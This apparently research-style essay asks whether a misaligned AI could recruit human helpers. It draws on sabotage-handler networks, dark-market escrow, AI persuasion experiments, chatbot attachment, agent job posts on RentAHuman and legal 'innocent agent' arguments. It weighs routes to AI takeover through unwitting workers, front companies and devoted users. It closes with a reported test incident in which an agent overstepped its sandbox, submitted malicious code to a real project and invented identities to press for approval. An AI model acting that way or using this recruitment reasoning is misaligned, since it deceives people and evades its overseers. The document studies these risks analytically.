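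The handler can keep working despite so many reports because he is beyond the reach of the police who receive them. UNITED24 Media's *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia. By Night, He Recruited Saboteurs* identifies a Cuban-born dance instructor in Russia who recruited at least a dozen agents for sabotage in four EU countries in 2024. Even if they all gave the police his name, officers in those countries could not arrest him while he stayed in Russia, so he doesn't need to keep his work secret as long as Russia protects him.

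Gangs have less protection than states do. In its first six months, GRIMM arrested 63 perpetrators, 40 people who supplied logistics or other help, 84 recruiters and six instigators, according to TechRadar's *Europol cracks down on violence-as-a-service network*. Instigators made up only 3 percent of the 193 arrests, though there are presumably fewer of them to catch. Recruiters protect instigators by writing to the strangers themselves, but they do so at considerable risk, since the police arrested more recruiters than perpetrators.

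Starting with small jobs replaces much of the vetting that militants and mafias do. A handler who pays €50 for a photograph of a shop learns whether the recruit follows instructions, and the recruit learns whether the handler pays. An undercover police officer can pass this test too, but learns only that somebody wants a photograph of a shop. Each further job also gives the handler more compromising information about the recruit, who usually has none about the handler. Levesque reports that some closed online groups obtain such information at the start by requiring candidates to download child sexual abuse material as proof of commitment.

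States also gain from failed attacks. In RUSI's *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026), the researcher Kinga Redlowska says such attacks serve Russia by "creating fear, draining security resources and testing response thresholds". An employer who needed the job to succeed would get much less for the same money.

### Poor work and early arrests

Disposable recruits often do poor work. In September 2024, a Russian network sent two teams to burn a Lithuanian manufacturer's military equipment, and the second failed to set it alight. Novinite reports that European authorities think Russia's use of intermediaries from the mercenary group Wagner to recruit saboteurs has made its campaign cheaper to expand, but less competent and less secret.

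Russia, the employer most associated with disposable agents, seems to have noticed the problem. Poland's internal security service says Russia is moving from individual recruits to "professional" networks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In ICCT's data, harder jobs also seem to go to people with stronger ties. One of the railway bombers had a long-standing relationship with Russian intelligence, and the Kremlin's supporters received the more ambitious tasks.

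A plan with several steps shows why. Suppose, again using invented rates, that each hired stranger has a 60 percent chance of doing his job and a 5 percent chance of reporting his employer. A plan that needs five strangers, one for each step, has an 8 percent chance of working, and there is a 23 percent chance that at least one of them reports the employer. If he hires three people for every step and needs only one of them to succeed, the plan's chance of working rises to 72 percent, but the chance that at least one of the 15 reports him rises to 54 percent. Hiring spares therefore works well for separate fires, but badly for a plan that one report could ruin.

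The working relationships are often short too. In one Israeli case, two men aged 18 and 20 were allegedly in contact with Iranian agents from mid-May until their arrest on 15 June. They documented the entrances and security measures of shopping malls and hospitals. JNS reports that the agents promised them hundreds of thousands of shekels. Someone who needed a helper to stay in the same job for a year could not rely on recruits like these, although recruits who last that long would naturally be rare in the cases on record.

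### Reputation scores and escrow

On anonymous drug markets, people can trade repeatedly without needing to know or like each other. Silk Road, which opened in 2011, let buyers rate sellers and held each payment in escrow until the buyer confirmed delivery.

Ratings work when a seller has more to lose from a bad review than he can gain by cheating. A seller who charges €100 for an order that costs him €80 to supply earns €20 by delivering and €100 by keeping the money and sending nothing. Cheating brings him an extra €80, the profit on four honest orders. He will deliver if a bad review would lose him more than four future orders, but a bad review will not deter him if he plans to retire next week.

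Escrow solves this problem by withholding the money from the seller, but the buyer then has to trust whoever holds it. Suppose a market handles a thousand €100 orders a day, keeps each payment for ten days and charges 5 percent. It earns €5,000 a day and holds €1 million of other people's money, or 200 days of income. An operator who expects the police to close the market within 200 days would make more by disappearing with the money. The operators of Evolution, another drug market, disappeared in March 2015 with bitcoin worth an estimated $12 million.

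The police can also take over a market and keep its reputation. In June 2017 Dutch police secretly gained control of Hansa, a large drug market, and ran it for about a month. Meanwhile, the authorities closed its main rival, AlphaBay, and many of AlphaBay's customers moved to Hansa, where the police collected their messages and delivery addresses. Hansa's ratings were genuine but reflected how it had behaved under its previous owners, because an account keeps its reputation when someone else takes control of it.

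These methods work less well for violence than for drugs. A drug buyer can order a small amount, judge it and come back, but a person who wants someone killed usually places one order and can't easily complain if he gets nothing. Besa Mafia, a website that offered contract killings in the mid-2010s, took its customers' bitcoin but never carried out a killing. If an arsonist and his employer disagreed about whether a warehouse had burned, whoever held the money would need evidence of the crime to settle the dispute, and would become another witness.

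A handler who pays for a series of small jobs builds a reputation with each recruit separately. Keeping that reputation gives him a reason to pay for each job as long as he wants the recruit to do another. He has no such reason after the last and most serious job, when he owes the most and the recruit is most likely to be in prison. A recruit who saw this coming would ask for payment in advance, and the handler would then have to trust him to do the job.

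### What AI already does for criminal recruiters

Levesque's study for EL PACCTO 2.0, an EU-funded programme against organised crime, covers Latin America, the Caribbean and the European Union. It describes a wide range of uses for AI in recruitment, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

| Use of AI | Levesque's evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Scam centres translate, send mass messages and change recruiters' faces in video interviews | Interviews with scammers, survivors and experts, and analysis of software | Documented |
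| Mexican cartels advertise with AI-made videos, images and music, and people take over when someone responds | Posts on social media | Documented, with only early signs that chatbots talk to recruits |
| A trafficking ring used AI to find vulnerable women through their online profiles | A 2022 police case, from an earlier EL PACCTO report | One reported case |
| Recruiters for violence and their recruits translate messages, while bots add likes and comments to posts that glorify gangs | An unnamed investigator | Observed, but nobody has counted how often |
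| Gangs use AI to choose vulnerable people for violence | An unnamed investigator's account of whom gangs target | Circumstantial, as Levesque says |
| AI finds, persuades and directs recruits without human help | An experiment on romance scams and arguments about what AI can do | Forecast |

Levesque says fully automated recruitment is credible but at an early stage. The emerging version still needs a person to adjust the scripts, choose the target groups and step in when necessary, he says. In an experiment he cites, 46 percent of people did what an AI asked after a week of conversation, compared with 18 percent for human operators. This suggests that an AI can get people to comply, but agreeing to a request in an online romance carries less risk than agreeing to burn down a warehouse.

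Levesque also claims that AI makes violence for hire viable on a large scale, but he does not compare networks that use AI with networks that do not. He acknowledges that no jurisdiction systematically records AI's part in recruitment cases, and for many of the capabilities he lists, he cites his own earlier article. EL PACCTO 2.0's English summary, *Study on the recruitment of organised crime through AI*, states that AI is already producing new tactics that the police are not trained to recognise, while the full study says only that AI could produce them.

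In 2025 Europol also speculated about "entirely AI-controlled criminal networks", according to TechRepublic's *Europol Warns Criminal Networks Are Embracing AI, Making Fraud Smarter*. The UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* raises the possibility that AI agents could sustain large-scale crime without human oversight, and sets out plans to measure the risk.

One of the better-supported details is that some recruits as young as 13 use AI to translate, write messages and seem older or more capable than they are. This helps recruiters reach more people but makes those people harder to judge. A recruiter who relies only on their messages may hire a frightened child while expecting a competent adult.

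### An AI in the handler's place

An AI would be well suited to recruiting for this work, which consists mostly of writing to strangers. Recruits would have no reason to be suspicious of an employer they never met, because other employers in this work don't meet their recruits either. The police have arrested many of the gangs' recruiters, but they could not arrest an AI. If they caught an arsonist hired by an anonymous account, they would probably suspect Russia or a gang before an AI.

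However, a misaligned AI would not have a safe country to operate from, as a state's handlers do. Russia can continue its operations after European governments blame it for an attack, but an AI's developers could shut the AI down once they learned what it was doing. Even an AI running outside its developers' control would depend on whoever owned the machines it ran on.

The AI would also have to pay people. A few hundred euros per job is not much, but the AI would need a source for the money. Levesque points out that someone who runs an AI model on their own hardware leaves no records with a provider, but the payments may still be traceable. Escrow could reassure recruits who doubted that the AI would pay, but it would add another party who could steal the money or pass information to the police.

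States and gangs also have human ties that an AI would lack. According to ICCT, Ukrainian refugees from occupied areas often heard from someone they had known before the war who now worked for Russian military intelligence. Other recruits came through friends or prison contacts, or believed in Russia's cause. An AI could pose as a political movement, as Russian handlers posed as British extremists, but posing as an old friend would be as risky as posing as a relative. When amateurs proved inadequate, Russia turned to professional networks, which an AI could not easily do. It might be able to hire an existing gang, but although the members would be more skilled than amateurs, they would also be better able to cheat or blackmail it.

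The AI's aims matter as much as its resources. If it wanted only disruption, it could accept many failures, as Russia does. But if it needed a machine installed correctly or a laboratory kept running for months, a botched job would achieve nothing and might draw attention to the site.

Providing a bank account falls between these two kinds of work, and many strangers already do it. Levesque cites a European police operation that identified 10,759 people who had moved criminal money through their accounts, along with 474 recruiters. The operation led to 1,013 arrests, so more than nine in ten of those identified were not arrested at that stage. An AI could probably find such people too, though each account would be useful only until the bank closed it or the account holder kept the money.

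## Whether an AI can win loyalty: persuasion experiments and cases of attachment

A hired stranger works for the fee and has little reason to protect whoever paid it. To win loyalty, an AI would have to make people want to help it and keep quiet. The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that this would be fairly easy, although it expects an AI seeking power to find quicker methods.

### The case for easy converts

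The argument starts from dictators such as Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon, who each won control of a state by getting other people to follow them. An AI could find someone with similar ambitions and help him do the same. It could back many such people at once, drop those who failed and concentrate on those who made progress. Once in power, one of them could order the building of the factories and weapons that the AI would need to manage without people. Luck played a part in these careers, but Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, and an AI could also wait for an opportunity.

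The essay concedes that religions find adults hard to convert and have often grown in other ways, such as high birth rates and conquest. But it suggests that a god who answers prayers would win converts more easily, and that chatbots have already won over some adults. People with "AI psychosis", a loose term for delusions that develop in long chatbot conversations, act in the interest of a chatbot's persona, and some ruin their lives for it. An AI might also need only a few well-placed converts. If the head of an AI company came to trust its model completely, the model could gain influence over software that runs almost everywhere and over nearly a billion chatbot users.

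Neither the dictator nor the company head is quite a loyal accomplice. A dictator who owed his rise to an AI would command the army and police afterwards, and could order them to seize its servers. According to the essay, surveillance will help future dictators control their subordinates, but it would not help the AI control the dictator. A company head who thought the model was benevolent would be an unwitting helper, however devoted, but could still do great damage before learning its real aim.

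Readers of the essay raised other doubts in the comments. One thinks AI will surpass people at mathematics long before persuasion, because evolution shaped the human mind to persuade. The same reader then wavers, because language models already write effective arguments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their opinions. Another replies that the forum attracts people who like careful reasoning. Charles Manson, whose followers killed for him, relied on drugs and power games, and a reader says these can't be reduced to arguments about what people stand to gain.

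A third reader imagines a likeable AI of ordinary intelligence. Several talented people become attached to it, and their trust in it lets them work together without knowing each other. This seems more plausible than an AI that can control everyone it meets. But the reader doubts that the engineers and security experts it would need are the people who fall for chatbots. Of the people this reader had seen declare love for one, most were older and about four fifths were women, though this is a personal impression and not survey data.

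The essay also reports the opposing view of a friend, who thinks that people notice new tricks and start to resist them, whereas software stays vulnerable until somebody repairs it. Experiments can test parts of both views.

### Debaters, canvassers and petitions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The experimenters didn't say whether the other party was a human or an AI. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

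The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, compared with a control group that chatted about a nonpolitical topic, and the canvassers moved it by 6.9. The AIs moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers. The debaters then had about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, but their results did not improve significantly.

The AIs lost their whole advantage over the coached debaters when the experimenters made them write as briefly and slowly as a person. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without that limit and 12 with it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Someone deciding whether to commit a crime may care less about the number of claims, so it is unclear how much of this advantage an AI recruiter would keep.

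In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AIs' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. This hardly matters to a recruiter who needs one favour, but one who needs continuing help would have to keep renewing the effect. That would take an AI little effort, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

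Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, studied people's actions more closely. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AIs asked people to sign one of eight real petitions with their own names and email addresses. After conversations averaging seven minutes, the share who signed exceeded the control group's by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

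The approaches that changed the most opinions differed from those that won the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion of a petition, but the worst of eight ways to get them to sign it. The AIs mainly changed the opinions of people who did not yet support the cause, while their effect on action was mainly among existing supporters. An AI looking for helpers might therefore gain more by finding sympathisers than by persuading opponents.

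One task also required a little effort from participants, who could click the screen up to 100 times to raise more money for the organisation behind the petition. Those who had talked to a persuasive AI clicked 2.3 more times on average, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition about child poverty.

### Persuasion outside the laboratory

People in these experiments had agreed to talk. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

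Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into such a conversation.

The covert chatbot had to wait for its topic to come up, so it may have had few chances to argue. It also tried to change a political opinion, whereas an AI seeking helpers might try to become a friend. Still, the result poses a problem for a cautious recruiter, because hints dropped into ordinary conversation are hard to report but seem to have little effect, while an open appeal works better but is easier to report. An AI could partly avoid this by appealing openly for something harmless and hiding its purpose, but then its helpers would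 be unwitting.

An AI's influence may be limited more by people's attention than by its skill at persuasion. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that persuading people is easier than getting them to listen. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds little sign of AI persuasion in the American elections of November 2026. When one campaign's chatbots texted voters, only 1.7 percent replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

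For every 10,000 voters, that makes 170 replies and between 17 and 34 long conversations. That is too few to win an election, but it might be enough for a recruiter who wanted five helpers. But the other 9,830 people would also have received the message, and any of them could report it if it looked suspicious.

Tadepalli adds that Republicans bought about 90 percent of the AI-made advertising and then did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because an advertisement can't respond to the person seeing it and many other things affect election results.

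Warnings seem to help people resist AI persuasion in some settings. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot persuaded 1,500 people in Britain less when it came with a notice that it was trying to persuade them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that short general warnings also help. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), where an AI argued people out of conspiracy theories, telling them that it would try to persuade them had no detectable effect, and their belief still fell by 9.1 points on average. A misaligned AI would not give this warning itself, so people would have to hear it from a developer, a government or the news.

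Complaints about covert AI persuasion might come late. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), moderators and users objected to the hidden automation and invented identities only after about four months of covert conversations, when the experiment had already ended. Reddit then banned the accounts. The accounts had only argued with users, though, and a request to break the law would probably have drawn complaints sooner.

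### Trust built over days and weeks

Romance scams offer a closer comparison with recruitment, because the scammer builds trust for weeks before asking for anything. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), the source of Levesque's figures of 46 and 18 percent compliance, describes a simulated scam. Volunteers texted with two partners for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day each. They believed that both were human, but one was an AI instructed to deny being an AI. The partners offered friendship rather than romance, and on the seventh day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

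Thirty-two people started the study and 22 finished, so the percentages amount to about ten people who did as the AI asked and four who did as the human asked. The volunteers reported significantly more trust in the AI than in the human. They sent the AI 70 to 80 percent of their messages, and one called its company "almost addictive".

The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and did this as part of their normal work. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that they were probably less effective than real scammers would be. The human and AI partners also recommended different apps, one a puzzle game and the other a productivity tool, which may account for part of the gap. The study shows that an AI can pass for a friend for a week and get a small favour.

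According to interviews with 145 people from inside scam operations, scammers drop anyone who answers rarely or keeps expressing doubts, and concentrate on lonely people who want a connection. This suits someone who plans to take a victim's savings and disappear. But a recruiter who needed a discreet helper would want nearly the opposite kind of person, because someone who readily believes one attentive stranger may also believe the next, who could be an undercover officer.

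Scam companies also leave the final request for money to senior staff, because a mistake at that point could waste weeks of preparation. An AI recruiter would face a similar risk when it first asked for something illegal.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a longer experiment that measured attachment. For a month, people talked with AIs that researchers had adjusted to seek a relationship more or less strongly. Each week the researchers asked how sad people felt when the conversations ended. This sadness rose by about 1.9 percentage points a week across all versions, and faster with the AIs that sought a relationship. Attachment was strongest when the AI sought a relationship moderately, and it grew even though the quality of the relationship declined over the month. An AI could therefore become harder to give up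 without becoming better company, but feeling sad when a conversation ends is a much weaker form of attachment than being willing to take a risk for the AI.

### Users who wanted a model back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, with GPT-5. Users protested on the social network X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company brought the old model back as an option. The protest kept GPT-4o available for about six more months, until OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT for good in February 2026.

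*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days, which came from only 381 accounts. About 27 percent of the posts expressed an attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent described it as part of the user's work. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, which shows that the protest lasted but not how many people took part.

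Users of Replika, a companion chatbot app, felt similar distress when its maker removed erotic roleplay. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that users' posts about the change contained more sadness and talk of loss than posts about the switch from GPT-4o. In another study, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology. A beloved pet was the only loss they expected to mourn more.

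*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) repeats a warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which would make their attachment a safety problem. The #keep4o protest partly fits this warning, since people worked to keep a model in service and their complaints changed a company's decision. But they were paying customers who could join without breaking the law or hiding anything, and many also objected to losing a choice they had paid for.

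There is much less evidence about people who serve a chatbot's persona. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* treats their existence as established but gives no count. Case reports could not provide one, because they cover only people whose trouble a doctor, relative or journalist noticed. They also cannot show what the chatbot caused. The essay supposes that these people are more mentally ill than average, and without a chatbot some might have formed the same delusion about a television presenter. A user who believes he is carrying out a persona's wishes may also have invented most of those wishes himself.

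### Four outcomes that people confuse

Writers on persuasion often treat evidence that an AI can change opinions as evidence that it could command followers. This inference combines four different outcomes, which the experiments above cover very unevenly.

| Outcome | Did these experiments measure it? | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| A changed opinion | Yes, with thousands of people | About 13 points after one conversation, and 2 points some months later |
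| A single act | Yes, when it was cheap and legal | More signatures, larger gifts from a £1 bonus, and an app installed |
| Sustained effort | Barely | 2.3 extra clicks out of a possible 100 |
| Secrecy under threat of prison | No | – |

A series of single acts could add up to sustained effort. If an AI made five requests, each with the 46 percent success rate of the request to install the app, and the answers were independent, about 2 percent of people would do all five. The real figure could be higher, because people who agree once are often the kind who agree again, or lower, because the requests would become more dangerous. Handlers who hire saboteurs also build up from small jobs, but they pay for each one.

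Researchers could not ethically threaten volunteers with prison, but they could run a milder test of secrecy. An AI could confide something to a volunteer during a week of friendly conversation, and an experimenter could then offer the volunteer money to reveal it. People in the cartel experiments in Rome faced a similar choice about each other. Comparing an AI friend with a human one would show whether the extra trust that Gressel and colleagues measured makes people more likely to keep a secret.

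Averages may also hide the people who matter most to this argument. If one user in a thousand became devoted to an AI, a study of 22 people would have about a 2 percent chance of including one. A study of a thousand would probably include at least one, but one devoted user would hardly change the average. Even if the rate were one in a million, a billion users would include about a thousand devoted people. The small effect of covert persuasion in the eight-week experiment therefore doesn't rule out the small number of converts that the essay's argument requires.

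The AI would still have to find out which of its devoted users it could trust. It would have seen their conversations, which would give it a better start than most recruiters have. But a thousand devoted users would include many who were ill, careless or unable to do anything useful.

### Recruits who need persuading

In his study of al-Qaeda's Saudi recruiters, Hegghammer remarks that a recruit who needs much persuading is untrustworthy. Someone who hesitates has shown that he might change his mind again.

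Several experiments support the remark. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), an AI increased people's belief in a conspiracy theory, and a later correction reversed the effect. Someone, perhaps using another AI, could likewise talk a helper out of something an AI had talked him into. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but found no evidence that such conversations could make people more confident. If that holds more widely, AI would be better at weakening a person's existing loyalties than at creating firm new ones.

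The petition experiments support the same conclusion, because the AIs produced action mainly among people who already sympathised. So an AI would do best to look for people who already shared its goals, such as people who wanted machines to run the world or an enemy to be defeated. But someone who agreed at once could be an undercover officer or a fantasist who would tell his friends, and the AI would have reason to distrust eager candidates as well as hesitant ones.

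Hegghammer's objection applies only partly to attachment, because people grow fond of a chatbot over months of ordinary use, without anyone having to argue them into it. The AI's difficulty making credible promises also matters less, since their reward is the conversation itself, which they have every day. They would also have a reason to keep quiet that a hired stranger lacks, because reporting the AI could mean losing it, and the #keep4o posts show how painful some people would find that.

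In the same posts, users also declared their devotion publicly, under their own accounts and with a hashtag anyone could search. An investigator looking for an AI's possible helpers could start with those accounts. But a study of public posts can only find people who post. Someone who felt ashamed of loving a chatbot, or who had agreed to keep a secret for it, would not appear in Wu's collection. The protesters also had a good reason to be loud, since they hoped publicity would save the model. They might have been discreet if silence had served that goal better, but no study has tested whether they could be.

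An arrest would put this kind of loyalty under unusual strain. A mafioso in prison may still have a brother who visits him and a boss who pays his family. A devoted user would lose his phone in jail, so the daily conversations that had rewarded his silence would stop. The police could also tell him that the AI had said the same affectionate things to hundreds of others.

The AI's developers could go further and run the same persona themselves, since they would probably have a copy of the model and some of the user's old conversations. They could then have it ask him to tell the police everything, and he would have no sure way to distinguish it from the one he had been protecting.

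## What AI agents have got people to do so far

AI agents already hire people without needing their loyalty. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, such as searching websites, writing messages and spending money. The software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his cofounder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website where agents can hire people for physical work, in early February 2026, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

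### A marketplace for hiring people

On 20 February two independent researchers, Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar, collected every job post then visible on the site. Their study, *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, covers 303 posts. Ninety-nine came through channels meant for software, 52 of them using keys that let any program send requests to the site and 47 using a standard connection that lets AI models work with outside services.

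A person may be directing the posts from these channels, either by writing a short script that posts twenty jobs or by dictating a job to an AI assistant and checking the text before it goes out. Mehta and Deshkumar found signs of automation, such as an account that posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart, but a script would leave the same signs. The figure of 99 may also be too low, because an agent using an ordinary web browser looks like a human visitor. Workers had no good way to tell whether an employer was a person or an AI, since the site labelled the employer as human in 300 of the 303 posts.

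Mehta and Deshkumar describe an agent's post asking someone to meet a particular person outside a venue in Barcelona at an exact time, with no apparent human review. They count the post as relevant to security. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* reprints what is evidently the same post, in which the agent asks someone to bring its user, David, a cold Pepsi, presumably at his request.

The researchers sorted the posts they considered abusive into six kinds.

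| Kind of abuse | Posts | Median pay per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Opening online or financial accounts for someone else | 8 | $13 |
| Posing as another person, for example in job interviews | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Checking or photographing places, or finding people | 12 | $10 |
| Following or commenting on social media accounts | 5 | $1 |
| Help with one-time login codes | 1 | $60 |
| Signing up to financial services to collect referral bonuses | 5 | $4 |

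The study's summary gives $25 per worker as the median price for all this, but that is the median for all the posts on the site, and most of the abusive work cost less.

The largest group is also the least clearly abusive. It includes seven posts from one automated system that paid people to phone a public organisation, in at least one case just to confirm its opening hours, and a request for photographs of a glacier. Mehta and Deshkumar worry that someone could use the same method to find out who works in a building or when it is empty, and that the worker would see only another dull errand. The concern is fair, but these posts are evidence only that the method exists, not that anyone has used it to do harm. One post in the study is harder to explain innocently because it asked someone to find a named individual in San Francisco and approach them in person.

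The researchers also wrote seven simple screening rules, which looked for signs such as certain keywords or a large number of very cheap places. The rules flagged 52 posts, and the researchers judged 51 of them genuine abuse. Only 35 posts appear in the six groups, and the study doesn't explain the difference. The researchers wrote the rules after reading the same posts, so the rules would probably catch fewer posts from someone trying to avoid them.

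### Many applicants, few jobs

The 303 posts offered 12,049 places for workers, because a single post can ask for hundreds of people to follow an account. About 295 of those places, or 2.4 percent, had been filled. The study confusingly describes this as 295 of the 303 posts being at least partly filled. That can't be right, because its data show only 39 posts with a worker assigned and nine partly filled, and 35 of the 37 posts marked as completed recorded no worker. A table in the study gives a lower share of filled places, 0.8 percent.

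The typical post attracted 29 applications, and some suspicious ones attracted far more. One of the posts about opening accounts drew 87, the request for help with login codes drew 79, and a post connected with the job-interview scheme drew 72. Applying takes little effort, though, and some of these people may have backed out once they learned what the job involved.

Some employers may have got what they wanted without hiring anyone. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it, sent a screenshot as proof and never heard back. The Ars Technica reporter worked on the site for two days and earned nothing. Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* describes a $40 job collecting a parcel in San Francisco that had 30 applicants but still wasn't done after two days. The site's most heavily promoted job, holding up a sign, was a contest that paid only three people. An AI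 that paid its workers on time would have been a better employer than most on the site.

RentAHuman reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of its launch, and 776,000 people had signed up by July, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). The site's home page advertises more than 787,000 profiles but doesn't give the number of completed jobs, which would be much more informative. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports more than 11,000 job ads, but this may count places for workers rather than separate ads, since the site displayed "12,049 total bounties" on the day that Mehta and Deshkumar found 303 posts.

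A few agents did get something done. Semafor mentions one that was helping to run a convention, noticed that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. Agents have also tried to post jobs on Upwork, an older freelance site. CDO Magazine quotes Upwork's Hayden Brown as saying they were "not very good at it" because they didn't understand the work well enough. This problem is probably temporary, and agents elsewhere have since managed to advertise jobs and interview applicants.

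### A crime divided into errands

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Joshua Krook of the University of Antwerp predicts that agents will use sites like these to commit crimes. An agent with a payment card and an account can hire people, and agents routinely break a large goal into smaller tasks. If an agent gives each task to a different person, every worker may do something legal without learning the overall goal.

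English law calls such a worker an innocent agent. Krook cites an old case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder because he had planned the poisoning and his wife hadn't known about it.

If an AI planned the crime, responsibility may not pass to anyone. The law treats the AI as property, its user may have asked only for something lawful, and its developer may not have intended or foreseen what it did. Krook considers five scenarios and asks whether the user, the AI, the developer and the worker would be liable in each. Of the 20 answers, one is a clear yes, for a user who deliberately sets an agent to commit a crime. Ten depend on factors such as what the person knew, and nine are no. Five of those nine are for the AI itself, which can't be liable in any of the scenarios,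 so only four rule out liability for a user, developer or worker.

The legal gap wouldn't necessarily help an AI stay hidden, because a worker who has broken no law can safely talk to the police. Krook points out that a worker who suspected something and chose not to ask may still be liable, and such a person has more reason to keep quiet. He also wants workers to be strictly liable, meaning liable whatever they intended, where the risk was common knowledge. This would make people more careful about accepting odd jobs, but it could also discourage someone who had already done one from reporting it, unless the law protected people who came forward.

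### How many harms can be divided this way?

Krook's most alarming example is a terrorist attack for which an agent hires several people to run ordinary, legal errands, such as buying supplies and renting storage. Someone would still have to put the supplies together and carry out the attack, and in the example that is presumably the user who wanted it. An AI without such a user would have to recruit someone to do this, and that person would know they were carrying out an attack.

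In another of Krook's examples, a user tells an agent to make lots of money. The agent starts an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people online to set up the company and organise its meetings. Here the workers do carry out the crime, but they would have many chances to notice it. Someone who ran the meetings every week would eventually see that the money came from new members.

Nobody seems to have tested how well people recognise their part in a divided crime, so the table below is only a rough judgement.

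| Harm | What strangers could do unawares | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information about a place | Almost all of it | Perhaps nobody, unless the place is obviously sensitive |
| Fraud using other people's accounts | Open an account or receive a payment | The bank, and then the account holder |
| Getting harmful software into use | Approve it or pass it on | Anyone who examines it |
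| Violence | Run errands beforehand | Whoever carries it out |
| Building up computers or factories behind a company | Most of the work, since it is lawful | Banks, auditors or officials who ask who owns the company |

The last row matters most for the larger scenarios of AI takeover. An electrician who wires a data centre doesn't usually know who ultimately owns it, and would have no reason to be suspicious. A misaligned AI with a company to hire through could therefore use many workers who didn't know they were working for an AI. It would be harder to hide this from the people who signed for the company.

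Splitting a plan into smaller errands also requires more workers, so it is safer only if each worker's chance of becoming suspicious falls enough to make up for the extra people. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose that a plan needs five workers, each with a 10 percent chance of becoming suspicious. The chance that at least one does is 41 percent. With 20 workers on smaller errands, the overall chance falls to 33 percent if each has a 2 percent chance of becoming suspicious, but rises to 46 percent if each has a 3 percent chance.

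A plan with more errands is also more likely to fail. If each worker does the job properly nine times out of ten, a plan with five errands works 59 percent of the time and a plan with 20 works 12 percent of the time, unless the AI can check the results and hire someone else. A worker who noticed nothing during the job may still recognise it on the news. That is too late to prevent a single attack, but it would make it hard for an AI to reuse the method.

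### Fake identities in a British test

The clearest case of an AI trying to get unwitting help came from a test that went wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures what new AI models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. In July 2026 it ran seven models on two simulated computer networks, where they had to reach protected data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. Of the 19 such actions AISI counted, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

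In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 came across a real open-source project, software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) explains that the agent mistakenly thought the project would give it a way into the simulated network. The agent proposed a change that contained malicious code. The project's maintainer had to approve the change, so the agent invented identities and used them to press for approval.

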